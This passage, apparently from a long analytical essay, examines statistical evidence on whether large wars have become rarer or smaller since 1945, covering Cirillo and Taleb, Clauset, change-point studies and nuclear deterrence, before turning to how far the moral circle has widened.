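Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average, which they call the shadow mean, is 36.9 million rescaled deaths per war above the threshold. The sample mean, the plain average of the recorded wars above the same threshold, is 17.7 million. Their estimate of the true average is therefore 2.08 times the observed one.

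The paper's parameters don't reproduce this result. Putting the printed values for the dual data (ξ = 1.5915 and σ = 496,668) into the formula gives about 3.05 × 10^7, which is 1.7 times the sample mean. A ξ of about 1.67 would give both the printed figure and the 4.04 × 10^7 that the paper reports for an upper limit of 9 billion people, so the calculation may have used a different fit from the one in the table. The difference between the printed and recalculated figures is small compared with the effect of the uncertainty in ξ. Moving ξ down or up by one standard error gives a range of 2.2 × 10^7 to 4.2 × 10^7, which includes the printed figure.

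The correction doesn't affect the paper's more cautious claim that the shadow mean is at least 1.5 times the sample mean, but it counts against bolder versions for rescaled data. The abstract of an early draft, quoted in *No peace in our time?*, put the true mean at "at least three times" the sample mean, and Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats this. For raw data, the published paper puts the shadow mean at between 1.6 and 7.5 times the sample mean. For rescaled data, the ratio comes close to three only at the lowest threshold, 50,000 deaths, where it is 2.88. But the paper's shadow means for thresholds of 50,000, 100,000 and 145,000 differ by the same amounts as the thresholds, which suggests that it used the same σ for all three. Under the generalized Pareto distribution, σ should shrink as the threshold falls. Adjusting it lowers the ratio at 50,000 to about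 1.9.

With the printed parameters, more than 60% of the shadow mean also comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than the Three Kingdoms wars, the worst in the record. By the symposium paper's percentiles for raw death tolls, 1% of conflicts would kill at least 26.8 million people and 0.1% at least 801 million, about eleven times the toll of the Second World War. The data set has about one conflict a year since 1500, so if conflicts continued at that rate, a war that large would occur about once every thousand years. That may be right, since nuclear weapons make such a war possible, but the evidence for it is a curve fitted mainly to much smaller wars.

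The shadow mean is a single average for the whole two thousand years, so a higher value raises the estimated danger of past and present wars alike. It therefore doesn't show whether war has declined, but it is a reason not to take comfort from the average of past wars.

The robustness checks have the same limitation. Cirillo and Taleb created 100,000 versions of the data by randomly deleting up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, and ξ was above 1 in more than 99% of them. They made another 100,000 by resampling the conflicts with replacement, and ξ was 1 or less in under 0.5%. Choosing death tolls at random between the low and high estimates barely changed ξ. These results are strong evidence that the sizes of wars have a very fat tail, even if many of the old death tolls are wrong. But shuffling the dates of all 565 conflicts would leave ξ exactly the same, so its stability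 is no evidence that the risk of war has been constant.

### How long a quiet stretch would have to last

In Cirillo and Taleb's raw data, conflicts with more than 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average. They therefore conclude that sixty years without one is far too short a period to show that such wars have become less likely.

If large wars start at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the probability of going t years without one is e^(−t/m), where m is the average wait in years. The raw data give an average wait of 93 years, so the probability of sixty years without a large war is 0.52, and such a stretch would be unremarkable. The rescaled data give an average wait of 35 years, which lowers the probability to 0.18. Researchers often require a probability below 5% before they reject chance as an explanation. Reaching that level would take about 280 years without a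 large war in the raw data, or about 105 in the rescaled data.

| Deaths over | Average wait, raw | Chance of 60 quiet years | Quiet years needed for 5% | Average wait, rescaled | Chance of 60 quiet years | Quiet years needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 93 | 0.52 | 279 | 35 | 0.18 | 104 |
| 10 million | 133 | 0.64 | 399 | 52 | 0.32 | 156 |
| 20 million | 247 | 0.78 | 740 | 73 | 0.44 | 219 |
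| 50 million | 346 | 0.84 | 1,035 | 104 | 0.56 | 311 |

Assuming there has been no war with over 5 million deaths since 1945, the gap had lasted 81 years by 2026. If the rate of such wars has not changed, the chance of a gap at least this long is 0.42 in the raw data and 0.10 in the rescaled data. If the gap continued, the chance would fall to 5% in about 2224 in the raw data and about 2050 in the rescaled data.

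The choice between raw and rescaled numbers therefore matters a lot here, and Cirillo and Taleb argue from the raw figure alone. That figure is hard to apply to the modern world. For most of the past two thousand years, fewer than 500 million people were alive, so a war that killed 5 million killed a larger share of the world's population than the First World War did. The long gaps between such wars in those centuries raise the average. With several billion people alive, we should expect wars of that absolute size more often, so a period without one is somewhat more surprising than the raw figure suggests.

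But the quiet may have been shorter than sixty years. A widely cited but disputed estimate puts deaths in the Second Congo War and its aftermath at 5.4 million, mostly from disease and hunger. After rescaling, a war around 1970 passes the 5 million mark with only about 2.6 million deaths, and Vietnam's government has put deaths in the Vietnam War at about 3 million. If the last such war ended in 1975, the quiet had lasted only forty years when the paper came out, and the chance of a quiet that long is 0.32.

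The paper's figures also give some reason to doubt that large wars arrived at a constant rate over the whole period. If they had arrived at random at a constant rate, the waits between them would differ from their average by about 74% of that average, or 68 years here. The paper reports 114 years, so large wars were more bunched together than a constant rate would normally produce, perhaps because the early records are patchy.

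None of these problems undermines the main point that a few quiet decades are weak evidence about very rare events. The economist Michael Spagat illustrated this in Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015). Suppose that until 1945 a war with more than 10 million deaths broke out every 100 years on average, and that since then the average has been every 500 years. That would be a huge improvement, but it could take centuries to show up in the record. By the formula above, we would need 300 quiet years to reject the old rate at the 5% level, and even at the new rate the world would have only a 55% chance of going that long without such a war.

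Seventy years without a world war are some evidence that war has declined, though probably much weaker evidence than most people would assume. A gap that long has a probability of 0.50 under Spagat's old rate and 0.87 under his new, lower one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should come to think the lower one about 64% likely.

### Looking for a trend

Cirillo and Taleb also tested whether the rate of large wars has been constant, using only the years since 1500 because older records miss too many wars. The gaps between wars roughly followed the pattern expected if wars occurred at random, and the length of one gap did not help predict the next. When they divided the period into equal intervals, they could not reject the hypothesis that a conflict was equally likely to fall in any of them. They concluded that humanity has been "as violent as usual" over the past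 500 years.

Missing records could keep this test from detecting a real decline. If historians know of nearly every large war since 1900 but only two-thirds of those in the sixteenth century, a constant number of recorded wars would mean that the true number had fallen by about a third. The symposium paper shows the number of recorded conflicts rising since 1500 and attributes this at least partly to better reporting. Without an estimate of how much reporting improved, we can't tell whether the true number rose, fell or stayed the same.

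The test is also badly suited to finding a recent change. Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads in 250 of 500 fair tosses, then becomes biased and lands heads in 35 of the next 50. The total of 285 heads in 550 tosses is well within the normal range for a fair coin, because the fair tosses far outnumber the biased ones. Tested alone, the last 50 give a result that a fair coin would produce less than 1% of the time. To detect a change after 1945, researchers need to compare the years before and after it, which the 2016 paper did not do. Clauset later ran a comparison of this kind on wars between states.

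Spagat also objects that Cirillo and Taleb start with a model that has no trend, find that the data don't reject it, and conclude that there is no trend. Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't prove it, and he expects that the same data wouldn't have rejected a model with a gradual decline either. He reported that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to share their data set, so others could not check it.

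Taleb examined the period after 1945 in a separate note, *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*. He observed that deaths naturally drop after any extreme event, much as the tallest person in a crowd usually stands next to someone shorter. He took the Second World War as a fixed starting point, drew about 206 later conflicts at random from his fitted distribution, and measured the slope of the best-fit line through the whole sequence. He repeated this 100,000 times. In the real data, deaths fell by about 156,000 per conflict. In the simulations, they fell by about 28,000 per conflict on average, with a standard deviation of 404,000, so the real decline was only about 0.3 standard deviations steeper than the average that chance alone produced.

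But this test could not have detected a complete end to killing in war. Suppose that each of the 206 conflicts after the Second World War had killed nobody. The best line through one value of 227 million followed by 206 zeros falls by only about 32,000 per conflict, which is almost exactly the average in the random simulations, so even total peace would have been indistinguishable from chance. Taleb is right about drops after a spike, but his failure to find a significant decline is almost no evidence about whether there was one.

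### The dispute with Pinker

Taleb criticized Pinker for years before the paper appeared in a journal. In 2012 he posted a draft called *The "Long Peace" is a Statistical Illusion*, and Pinker answered on his own website, as This View of Life (2012) reported. Taleb distinguishes between "Mediocristan", where no single case has much effect on the total, and "Extremistan", where one case can outweigh all the rest. He puts deaths from knives and fists in the first and deaths from heavy shells and nuclear weapons in the second. He accused Pinker of mixing the two and using a fall in crime to draw conclusions about war. He also compared Pinker to Ben Bernanke, the American central banker who announced a "great moderation" in economic life in 2004, three years before a financial crisis.

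In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replied that Taleb had attacked his book without reading it carefully. Pinker's chapter on major war discusses random streaks and fat tails at length. It is one of six chapters on declines in violence, and the others cover subjects such as slavery, torture and violent crime, which do not follow the statistics of war. He had described a fall in war among great powers and among developed countries, and had said repeatedly that a catastrophic war could still happen.

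He did argue that luck was an unlikely explanation for the long peace. Wars among developed countries had fallen almost to zero, and these countries no longer seriously planned wars against one another. Conquest of territory had nearly vanished, and countries had cut conscription and the share of their income spent on armed forces. He added that some scholars had noticed these changes more than thirty years earlier, so the reasons for the peace had not simply been invented after a long quiet stretch.

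This is the best answer to the waiting-time argument, because it relies on evidence other than the dates and sizes of wars. Spagat gives the example of a losing football team that hires a new coach and several better players, then wins four matches in a row. It would be foolish to forecast the team's next season from its results alone. But this kind of evidence is harder to weigh than a count of wars. Taleb could point out that the historian Henry Buckle also thought war was in steady decline in the century before the two world wars. Buckle was writing in 1858, after nearly forty years of relative peace in Europe, and he asked how much of the improvement was due to "our moral feelings".

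Pinker also held that the chance of war may have fallen while the damage from the worst possible war has grown, so it is meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall. Cirillo and Taleb called it incoherent to say that violence has dropped but the risk of extreme events may not have, and compared it to calling a man extremely virtuous except for the day he shot thirty students. They argued that extreme events determine almost all of the average level of violence.

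Both sides are partly right. The expected number of war deaths per year is the number of wars per year multiplied by the average deaths per war. If wars become half as frequent and their sizes follow the same distribution, expected deaths fall by half, even though the worst possible war is as bad as ever. But if new weapons double the average size of a war over the same period, expected deaths stay the same. We don't know the average size well enough to rule this out, since the shadow mean varies by almost a factor of two as ξ goes from one standard error below its estimate to one above.

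The argument resumed in the statistics magazine *Significance* when a reader asked how likely a third world war was this century. Spagat answered in *What are the chances of World War III?* that nobody knows. He thought a huge war possible but "extremely unlikely", citing the near disappearance of wars between great powers, and he found the view he attributed to Cirillo and Taleb too pessimistic. Cirillo and Taleb replied in the magazine with *What are the chances of war?* (2016), and a last round of letters followed later that year. In a draft of their reply, *What are the chances of a third world war?*, they denied being pessimistic or optimistic. They argued that the data do not support a structural change, and that it takes much more data to establish a fall in violence than a rise, because one enormous war could show at once that we had underestimated the risk, while no single quiet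 year can show that we had overestimated it.

### What the paper supports

Cirillo and Taleb sometimes claim that the data show no decline in the risk of large wars, and sometimes make the stronger claim that the risk has not declined. In the symposium paper they write "we cannot say" whether the world has entered a more peaceful era, which fits the waiting times they report between large wars. A few pages later they state flatly that there is no trend and that humanity is as belligerent as ever. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim, because the quiet since 1945 could easily have come from a process with constant risk or from one in which the risk fell by four-fifths.

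Both claims are about the underlying risk of war, and both are consistent with the fact that war has killed a much smaller share of the world's people since 1945 than in the three decades before. The share killed can fall for a time even if the risk has not changed. But forecasts depend on the underlying risk, as do inferences about the character of the people who start wars. The paper removes the easiest argument for treating the long peace as evidence that rulers now have better values, which is that so many quiet years could not be luck. The case then has to rest on what rulers and states have done differently, and why.

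The paper's findings don't apply to homicide, because its data exclude events that killed fewer than 3,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb argue that a fall in homicide makes little difference to anyone's total risk of a violent death, and their figures support this. About 330 conflicts above the threshold in two thousand years, with an average of 30 million rescaled deaths each, come to roughly 70 deaths per 100,000 people a year, compared with a world homicide rate of about 5. But their argument is about the risk of dying, and the long fall in European homicide is still evidence that ordinary people's behavior changed.

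## Tests for a change in the record of wars between states

Unlike Cirillo and Taleb, other researchers have compared the years before and after 1945. They mostly study wars between states since the early nineteenth century, for which the records are better. Many start from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist who collected statistics on what he called deadly quarrels.

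### Richardson's model

Richardson studied wars from 1820 to 1945 and claimed that new wars start at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law, so the chance of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α) for some fixed α. Neither rule changes over time, so the model is stationary. Richardson still had some hope that the world was improving. His theory predicted more wars as the world's population grew, but the number had fallen slightly, which he called "a suggestion, but not a conclusive proof" that people had become less warlike.

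Clauset tested the model on 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, using data from the Correlates of War project, which most scholars of war use. The power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and the best estimate of α is 1.53 ± 0.07. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. To check the fit, Clauset generated artificial war sizes from the power law and artificial gaps between wars from a constant rate. The artificial data fitted the rule at least as badly as the real data did in 78% of cases for the sizes and 13% for the gaps. Neither rule fails the test, though the constant rate does less well.

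The exponent α gives the chance of a war of one particular size. To get the chance that a war is at least that large, we subtract one:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore cuts the chance of a war at least that large to about 30% of what it was. By this formula, about 1.6% of wars above the threshold should be at least as deadly as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million battle deaths. Among 51 wars, the model predicts about 0.8 wars of that size, close to the one that occurred.

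Clauset's exponent α can be converted to Cirillo and Taleb's tail parameter ξ with the formula ξ = 1/(α − 1). This gives a ξ of 1.89, compared with their 1.50 for raw death tolls. The gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, and Cirillo and Taleb's data also include civilians and civil wars. Both values are above 1, so both fitted distributions have an infinite average.

### Clauset's simulated histories

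Clauset calls a war large if it is in the top quarter by battle deaths, which means at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, ten of them in 1914 or later. Five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

Clauset simulated many alternative histories to find out whether chance could produce such a lull. Each history keeps the real starting years of the 95 wars but gives every war a death toll drawn at random from the 95 real ones. The same death toll can be drawn more than once, so a minor war of the 1860s might get the death toll of the Second World War, or two wars might, or none. Of these histories, 62% had a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% had a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939.

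The 62% is the chance that such a lull turns up somewhere in 181 years. The chance of a lull in one particular period is much lower. If the 24 large wars had started at random times across the whole record, there would be about a 10% chance that five or fewer started in the last 64 years. The 10% figure is the right one to use if we had a reason to single out the 1940s before seeing what came next, and the invention of the atomic bomb is arguably such a reason. But scholars began to write about the long peace because it had already lasted a long time, and starting the period in 1940 leaves out the Second World War, which makes the lull look more unusual. Even 10% is above the usual 5% threshold for rejecting chance.

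The simulation keeps the real starting years, so it can detect a change in the size of wars but not in how often they start. Clauset also tried two other versions, in which the number of large wars varied more, and reached similar conclusions.

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) then extends the simulated histories beyond 2003, with new wars starting at the historical rate, and assumes that the real world continues to have a large war every 12.8 years. It would take another 100 to 140 years before 95% of the simulated histories had more large wars than the real world. If there had been no large wars after 2003, it would have taken only a few decades less, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine has ruled that out.

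### Why a real change could go unnoticed

Clauset's test has little power because the record contains only 24 large wars, so it would often miss a real change. Suppose the danger of a large war permanently halved after 1939. We would then expect about five large wars in the next 64 years, instead of about ten at the old rate. To reject the old rate at the 5% level, we would have to see four or fewer, which would happen only about 41% of the time even if the danger had halved.

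Clauset acknowledges this weakness and concludes only that any change "cannot have been a dramatic shift". But the observed rate of large wars roughly halved. The data are compatible with a lasting drop of that size, which would be among the great achievements of the twentieth century. They are also compatible with a constant risk, under which a war at least as deadly as the Second World War has a 43% chance of occurring in any given century.

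A constant risk of war would be strange, because the number of states has grown almost tenfold in 200 years, and trade, medicine, weapons and population have all changed enormously. Clauset calls the apparent stability a mystery and suggests that opposite trends may have cancelled out. European states stopped fighting one another while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, some rulers did become more restrained, even though the change isn't visible in the worldwide total.

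### Searching for the date of a change

A change-point analysis tries every possible date and picks the one where the wars before and after differ most. In a University of Oslo blog post, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort applied one to the same 51 wars and found the clearest break in 1965, when the Vietnam War escalated. The best estimate of α was 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it. By the formula above, the chance that a war over the threshold would kill a million people in battle fell from about 11% to 1%.

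Comparing the two periods gave a probability of 0.007 that chance alone would produce so large a difference. That figure overstates the evidence, because Hjort had searched for the date with the greatest contrast before testing it. A general test for a change at any date found nothing significant, and a version designed to detect this kind of change gave a probability of 0.06.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the sizes of all 95 wars instead of only the largest. For each possible dividing point τ, they fitted one curve f to the earlier wars, with parameters a, and another to the later wars, with parameters b. They scored the pair by how probable it made the real data:

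score(τ) = max over a and b of [ Σ(i ≤ τ) log f(yᵢ; a) + Σ(i > τ) log f(yᵢ; b) ]

Here yᵢ is the size of the i-th war. The best score came at 1950, the year the Korean War began.

Cunen (2018) warns in the doctoral thesis *Wars and Whales* that this method returns a date even when nothing has changed, so researchers must also estimate how big the change was. The team compared the 75th percentile of battle deaths (the size that a quarter of wars exceed) before and after the break, and found a significant fall. The date is very uncertain, and Cunen describes the result as a way of generating hypotheses. Hjort (2023), in *War, Peace .. and the Long Peace*, extended the record to 2023, bringing it to 97 wars. The fall in the 75th percentile was still significant, with a probability of 0.022, but the fall in the median was not.

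Using all 95 wars gives the test more power but a less relevant answer. Most of the wars killed fewer than 10,000 people in battle, and these smaller wars heavily influence the fitted curves. The test can therefore clearly show a change in the size of ordinary wars even if the risk of another world war hasn't changed.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for several changes and did not assume any particular curve. They put the wars in order and divided them into segments of wars with similar sizes. Adding a division always improves the fit, so they added a penalty for each one and chose the divisions with the lowest total of misfit and penalties. They first tested the available methods on artificial power-law data in which they knew where the changes were. Most methods did badly, and many detected changes that weren't there.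 They therefore used two different penalty rules and had high confidence in a change only if it appeared under both.

They ran this procedure on the Correlates of War data, this time including civil and colonial wars, and on a revised list by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch. They found changes around 1910 and 1950 in both datasets, and others near the 1830s and in 1994. The 1994 change was clearest when they divided deaths by world population. They found no change in wars where neither side was a state, so the method does not find breaks everywhere. The dates are approximate, and the abstract of the published version, *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (2020), dates the earliest change no more precisely than the early to middle nineteenth century.

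The changes at 1910 and 1950 mark the start and end of an exceptionally violent period. They are good evidence that wars after 1950 were smaller than those of the previous forty years, but weaker evidence that they were smaller than those of the nineteenth century. This distinction matters for the argument that people improve as they grow richer, because the violent period began in Europe when Europeans were richer than ever before.

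Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, analyzed 570 wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007. For each possible dividing year, van Weezel estimated the probability that the share of wars above a given size fell after that year, then averaged over sizes. With raw battle deaths, the probability never exceeded 0.37. With deaths divided by world population, it stayed above 0.66 for every year from 1940 and peaked in 1947. Van Weezel considers a decline likely at 0.66, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance that there was no decline.

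### Counting the colonial wars

All these studies rely on the Correlates of War data or on lists derived from them. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, argue that the list of wars between states makes the nineteenth century look far too peaceful. ("Hemoclysm" was coined for the bloodshed of the first half of the twentieth century.) For most of the period before the First World War, a war got onto this list only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. As a result, the list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European armies were conquering much of both. The list also shows China at peace until 1884, decades after the Opium Wars.

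Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel instead used a newer data set, Project Mars, by the political scientist Jason Lyall. It covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, each of which killed about 500 or more soldiers in battle, whether or not the two sides were recognised states. About 1.34 of these wars began each year between 1800 and 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be below 0.0001.

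The evidence for a fall gets weaker as the wars get larger. For wars above the median size of about 4,200 killed, the corresponding probability is a little over 0.03. For the largest quarter of wars, there is no good evidence of a fall.

| Period | Wars starting per year | Wars with over 100,000 killed in battle | Average gap between these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19th century | 1.5 | 3 | 33 years |
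| 1900–1950 | 1.04 | 7 | 7 years |
| 1951–2011 | 0.80 | 4 | 15 years |

From 1800 to 1950, ten wars each killed more than 100,000 people, an average of one every 15 years. The rate after 1950 was the same. Far more people were alive in the later period, so each person's risk fell, but rulers let wars grow this large just as often. There were too few of these wars to show whether the underlying rate changed. Spagat and colleagues calculate that for wars above the median size, their test would miss a 30% fall in frequency more than half the time.

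The size of the decline also depends on the baseline. The number of wars fell most sharply compared with the nineteenth century, when European states were building empires. Compared with 1900 to 1950, the fall after 1950 would have a probability of 0.07 if the rate of wars had not changed, which isn't significant by the usual standard. Earlier studies had also picked out 1950 from data that cover many of the same wars, so the date was not an independent guess.

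### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Wars | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 between states | Number of large wars | No detectable change |
| Nygård and colleagues | 95 between states | Sizes of all wars | Smaller, most likely from 1950 |
| Fagan and colleagues | All types | Sizes of all wars | Several changes, including 1910 and 1950 |
| Van Weezel | 570 between and within states | Share of wars above a given size | Smaller from 1947, but only relative to population |
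| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional | Number of wars above a given size | Fewer after 1950, unclear for the largest |

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Wars could become rarer without becoming smaller, and ordinary wars could shrink without making a catastrophic war less likely. There are only a couple of dozen cases of the most destructive wars, so a researcher who looks only at those will rarely detect a change. Including smaller wars provides enough cases to find one, but that change may not extend to the wars that cause most of the deaths.

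The findings sometimes conflict even on the same question. In the Correlates of War list, wars between states were smaller after 1950. In Project Mars, the typical war killed more soldiers after 1950 than before, unless we divide deaths by world population. One likely reason is that Project Mars adds many small colonial wars to the nineteenth century, which lowers the typical death toll for that period. Including these wars strengthens the case that war became rarer, because it raises the number of early wars, but weakens the case that war became less deadly.

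Errors in the death counts also make the record harder to interpret. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006), in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, found irregularities in the Correlates of War figures that had hidden a fall in the risk of dying in battle. Revised figures for 1900 to 2002 show that the risk fell after the Second World War and again around the end of the Cold War. The Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s ranks third in size in the list of wars between states, but Spagat and colleagues report that its count is at least double the true number. A single error like that can noticeably change a test that has only five large wars after 1940.

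On balance, wars between organised armies have probably become less frequent since 1950, and the average person's risk of dying in one has fallen. It remains unknown whether the danger of a very large war has fallen too.

### Opportunities to fight and soldiers who survive

The number of wars per year may be a poor measure of how willing states are to fight. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that we should divide the number of wars by the number of opportunities for war. As the philosopher Mogensen summarises the proposal, we should count wars between states per "politically relevant dyad", roughly a pair of states that could fight each other. Bolivia and Nepal have no realistic way to go to war, so the long peace between them is not evidence that either is unwilling to fight.

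The choice of pairs matters because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of states. With n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 states make 780 pairs and 190 states make 17,955. If we divided by all of them, an unchanged number of wars would look like a 96% decline. Clauset objects to dividing by pairs at all, because this assumes that every pair is equally likely to go to war and does so independently of the others, but alliances pull many states into the same war. Counting only the relevant pairs removes most of the artificial decline. Using this measure, Braumoeller found no fall in the use of force after 1945 until the Cold War ended. Like Clauset, Braumoeller found no significant difference between the power laws for war sizes before and after the Second World War.

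Better medicine complicates the record of battle deaths, as it does the record of homicide. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that better care for the wounded makes wars look smaller than equally heavy fighting would have looked a century ago. Suppose 40,000 soldiers are hit in a war. If one in four dies, the war has 10,000 battle deaths, and if one in ten dies, it has 4,000. At the lower death rate, the war would fall below Clauset's threshold for the power law, even though just as many soldiers were hit. A smaller war could fall below the 1,000-death cutoff and drop out of the Correlates of War data.

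Spagat and colleagues accept that better medical care has reduced war deaths, at least in rich countries. They reply that this explains part of the decline rather than refuting it. But the part due to medical care is not evidence that rulers have shown more restraint in starting wars.

Medicine also biases the record in the opposite direction. Until the Second World War, American soldiers died far more often from disease than from enemy action, and counts of battle deaths leave those losses out. Total deaths from war have therefore probably fallen faster than battle deaths, but again mainly because of hygiene and drugs.

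### Escalation and recent wars

If restraint doesn't show up clearly in how often states fight, it might show up in how they behave once a war has begun. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied how fighting changed from year to year in wars between 1946 and 2008. They divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's:

λₜ = xₜ₊₁ / xₜ

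A λ of 1 means that as many people died as in the year before, and a λ of 10 means that ten times as many did. Escalation and de-escalation were about equally common. In each additional year of a war, there was about a 10% chance that deaths would at least double and a 1% chance that they would grow tenfold or more.

The team then simulated wars by drawing a length, a first-year death toll and a series of escalation factors from the real data. When they left escalation out, the simulations of wars between states produced too few very large ones. This suggests that most large wars became large by escalating, rather than by starting with especially heavy fighting or lasting especially long. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, perhaps because rebels run out of recruits and money sooner than governments do. Very large wars between states were as likely to escalate further as to de-escalate.

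The result for wars between states is less certain than the one for civil wars. It draws on only 22 wars, some of them between a state and an outside group. To match the historical sizes of these wars, the team had to assume that they start about twenty times larger than civil wars and escalate faster. Some wars' deaths are also spread evenly over several years in the data, which makes the fighting appear steady more often than it was. Still, the study offers no evidence that governments after 1945 had learned to stop their wars from growing.

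Recent wars make the long peace look less secure. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which includes conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946, though most were within states. The Peace Research Institute Oslo estimated about 129,000 battle deaths that year, or roughly 1.6 per 100,000 people worldwide. The Korean War alone killed about 8 soldiers per 100,000 people worldwide in each of its three years. The average person's risk of dying in battle is therefore still well below its level in the early 1950s.

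The war in Ukraine is the most important addition to the record of wars between states. Spagat and colleagues judged in 2023 that it was almost certainly already among the largest quarter of conventional wars since 1800. It weakens the idea that conquest by a major power had become unthinkable, but it doesn't overturn the decline they found, since their estimates allow for some wars of this size.

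### Peace under nuclear weapons

Even if the long peace reflects a real change, it does not show that rulers' values improved. Nuclear weapons could have produced the same peace by making war between the leading powers too dangerous.

Suppose a ruler attacks because he expects to gain 10 units of whatever he cares about from a conquest and lose 5 in the fighting. If his enemy then acquires nuclear weapons, and a nuclear reply would mean a loss of 1,000, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of that reply is below 0.5%. Even a 1% chance would deter him, though he wants the territory as much as before and cares no more about the people he would have killed.

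If nuclear deterrence explains the peace, we should expect the nuclear powers to avoid fighting one another directly but still fight elsewhere and arm heavily. That is largely what happened. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly, but they backed opposite sides in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and both built enormous arsenals.

The timing fits as well, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and several change-point studies put the break within a few years of that date. Spagat and colleagues cite the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that many American policymakers regarded nuclear war as winnable, and even desirable, while the United States was far ahead. During and just after the Korean War, opinion shifted towards living with the Soviet Union and China. If these policymakers grew more cautious because the other side was catching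 up, their caution reflected incentives rather than a new concern for Soviet lives.

Nuclear deterrence can't be the whole explanation. Van Weezel notes that war has also declined in Central and South America, where no state has nuclear weapons. Israel's nuclear weapons did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking it in 1973, and Britain's did not stop Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982. The great powers were also at peace for long stretches of the nineteenth century, though those periods were shorter than the present one. And both sides learned a lesson from the Korean War that did not depend entirely on nuclear weapons. North Korea tried to conquer the South and failed, then the American-led forces tried to take the North and failed too, and more than half a million soldiers died.

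But most of these other explanations also concern what a state would lose by going to war, and they don't show whether rulers came to care more about the people they might kill. Evidence of better values would have to come from cases in which a state could have gained by attacking, faced little risk of retaliation and still held back. The absence of war between nuclear powers isn't such evidence, because each could destroy the other.

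## How far the moral circle has widened

The evidence on whether the moral circle has widened comes from laws, customs and, since the 1930s, opinion polls. Death counts are a poor guide to whom people care about, because a country can go a century without a war and still treat slaves, women or foreigners as though their interests hardly mattered.

### From Lecky to Singer

The historian W. E. H. Lecky gave the idea its classic form in *History of European Morals* (1869). He wrote that kindness at first covers the family, then a class, a nation, a group of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. He expected people in different ages to share this tendency, but not the same standards. According to Sauer's *Moral Teleology*, Lecky also thought that these expansions are seldom complete, because people care less about a compatriot than a relative, and less still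 about a stranger.

The philosopher Peter Singer opened *The Expanding Circle* (1981) with Lecky's passage and added an explanation of how the circle widens. A person who has to justify his conduct to others needs reasons that they could accept too. If a villager defends watering his cattle first every morning by saying that it suits him, each neighbour can say the same. If he says that his cattle have the farthest to walk, the neighbours may agree, but he must then give up his place to anyone whose cattle walk farther. His reasons have become impartial, though so far only among villagers.

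A villager who refuses travellers water because they aren't from his village is reasoning like someone who puts himself first, with "us" in place of "me". Singer argued that people who are used to weighing interests impartially within a group can come to see their own group as one among many, and eventually their own species too. He compared reasoning to an escalator, since someone who steps on for a limited purpose may be carried farther than they intended.

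People can resist this pressure. If the travellers are few and weak, the villager can send them away without giving a reason. The timing is also a puzzle. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern points out that Western philosophers have reasoned about ethics for 2,500 years, while the celebrated improvements came late and in jumps that don't match the number of people thinking about the subject.

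Sauer objects to arranging the moral circle by kinship, as some writers do, with the self in the middle and distant relatives farther out. He argues that concern doesn't follow family ties so closely, since plenty of people would put a pet before a grandparent, or a friend before a sibling. He also agrees with the philosopher Michael Huemer that some moral improvements bring nobody new into the circle. Giving up duelling and foot-binding, for example, ended harmful practices among people who already counted. A society could therefore improve a great deal morally without widening its circle.

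### Measuring a person's circle

Earlier researchers had usually named only a few kinds of being and asked people to say yes or no to including each in their circle of concern. In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) built a broader measure, the Moral Expansiveness Scale. It lists 30 people, animals and things, three from each of ten categories: family and friends, the person's own group, outsiders, revered people, stigmatised people, villains, more sentient animals, less sentient animals, plants and the environment.

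The person taking the test puts each of the 30 into one of four zones:

- The inner circle (3 points) is for those whose welfare the person feels obliged to protect and personally responsible for.
- The outer circle (2 points) is for moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
- The fringes (1 point) are for minimal concern and no obligation.
- The area outside (0 points) is for anything that it would be extreme or nonsensical to worry about.

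The total score runs from 0 to 90. In the first study, 117 Americans recruited online averaged 44.2. They showed the most concern for family and friends, followed by their own group, revered people, stigmatised people and outsiders. The more sentient animals ranked highest among the non-humans, and villains ranked last overall, below plants.

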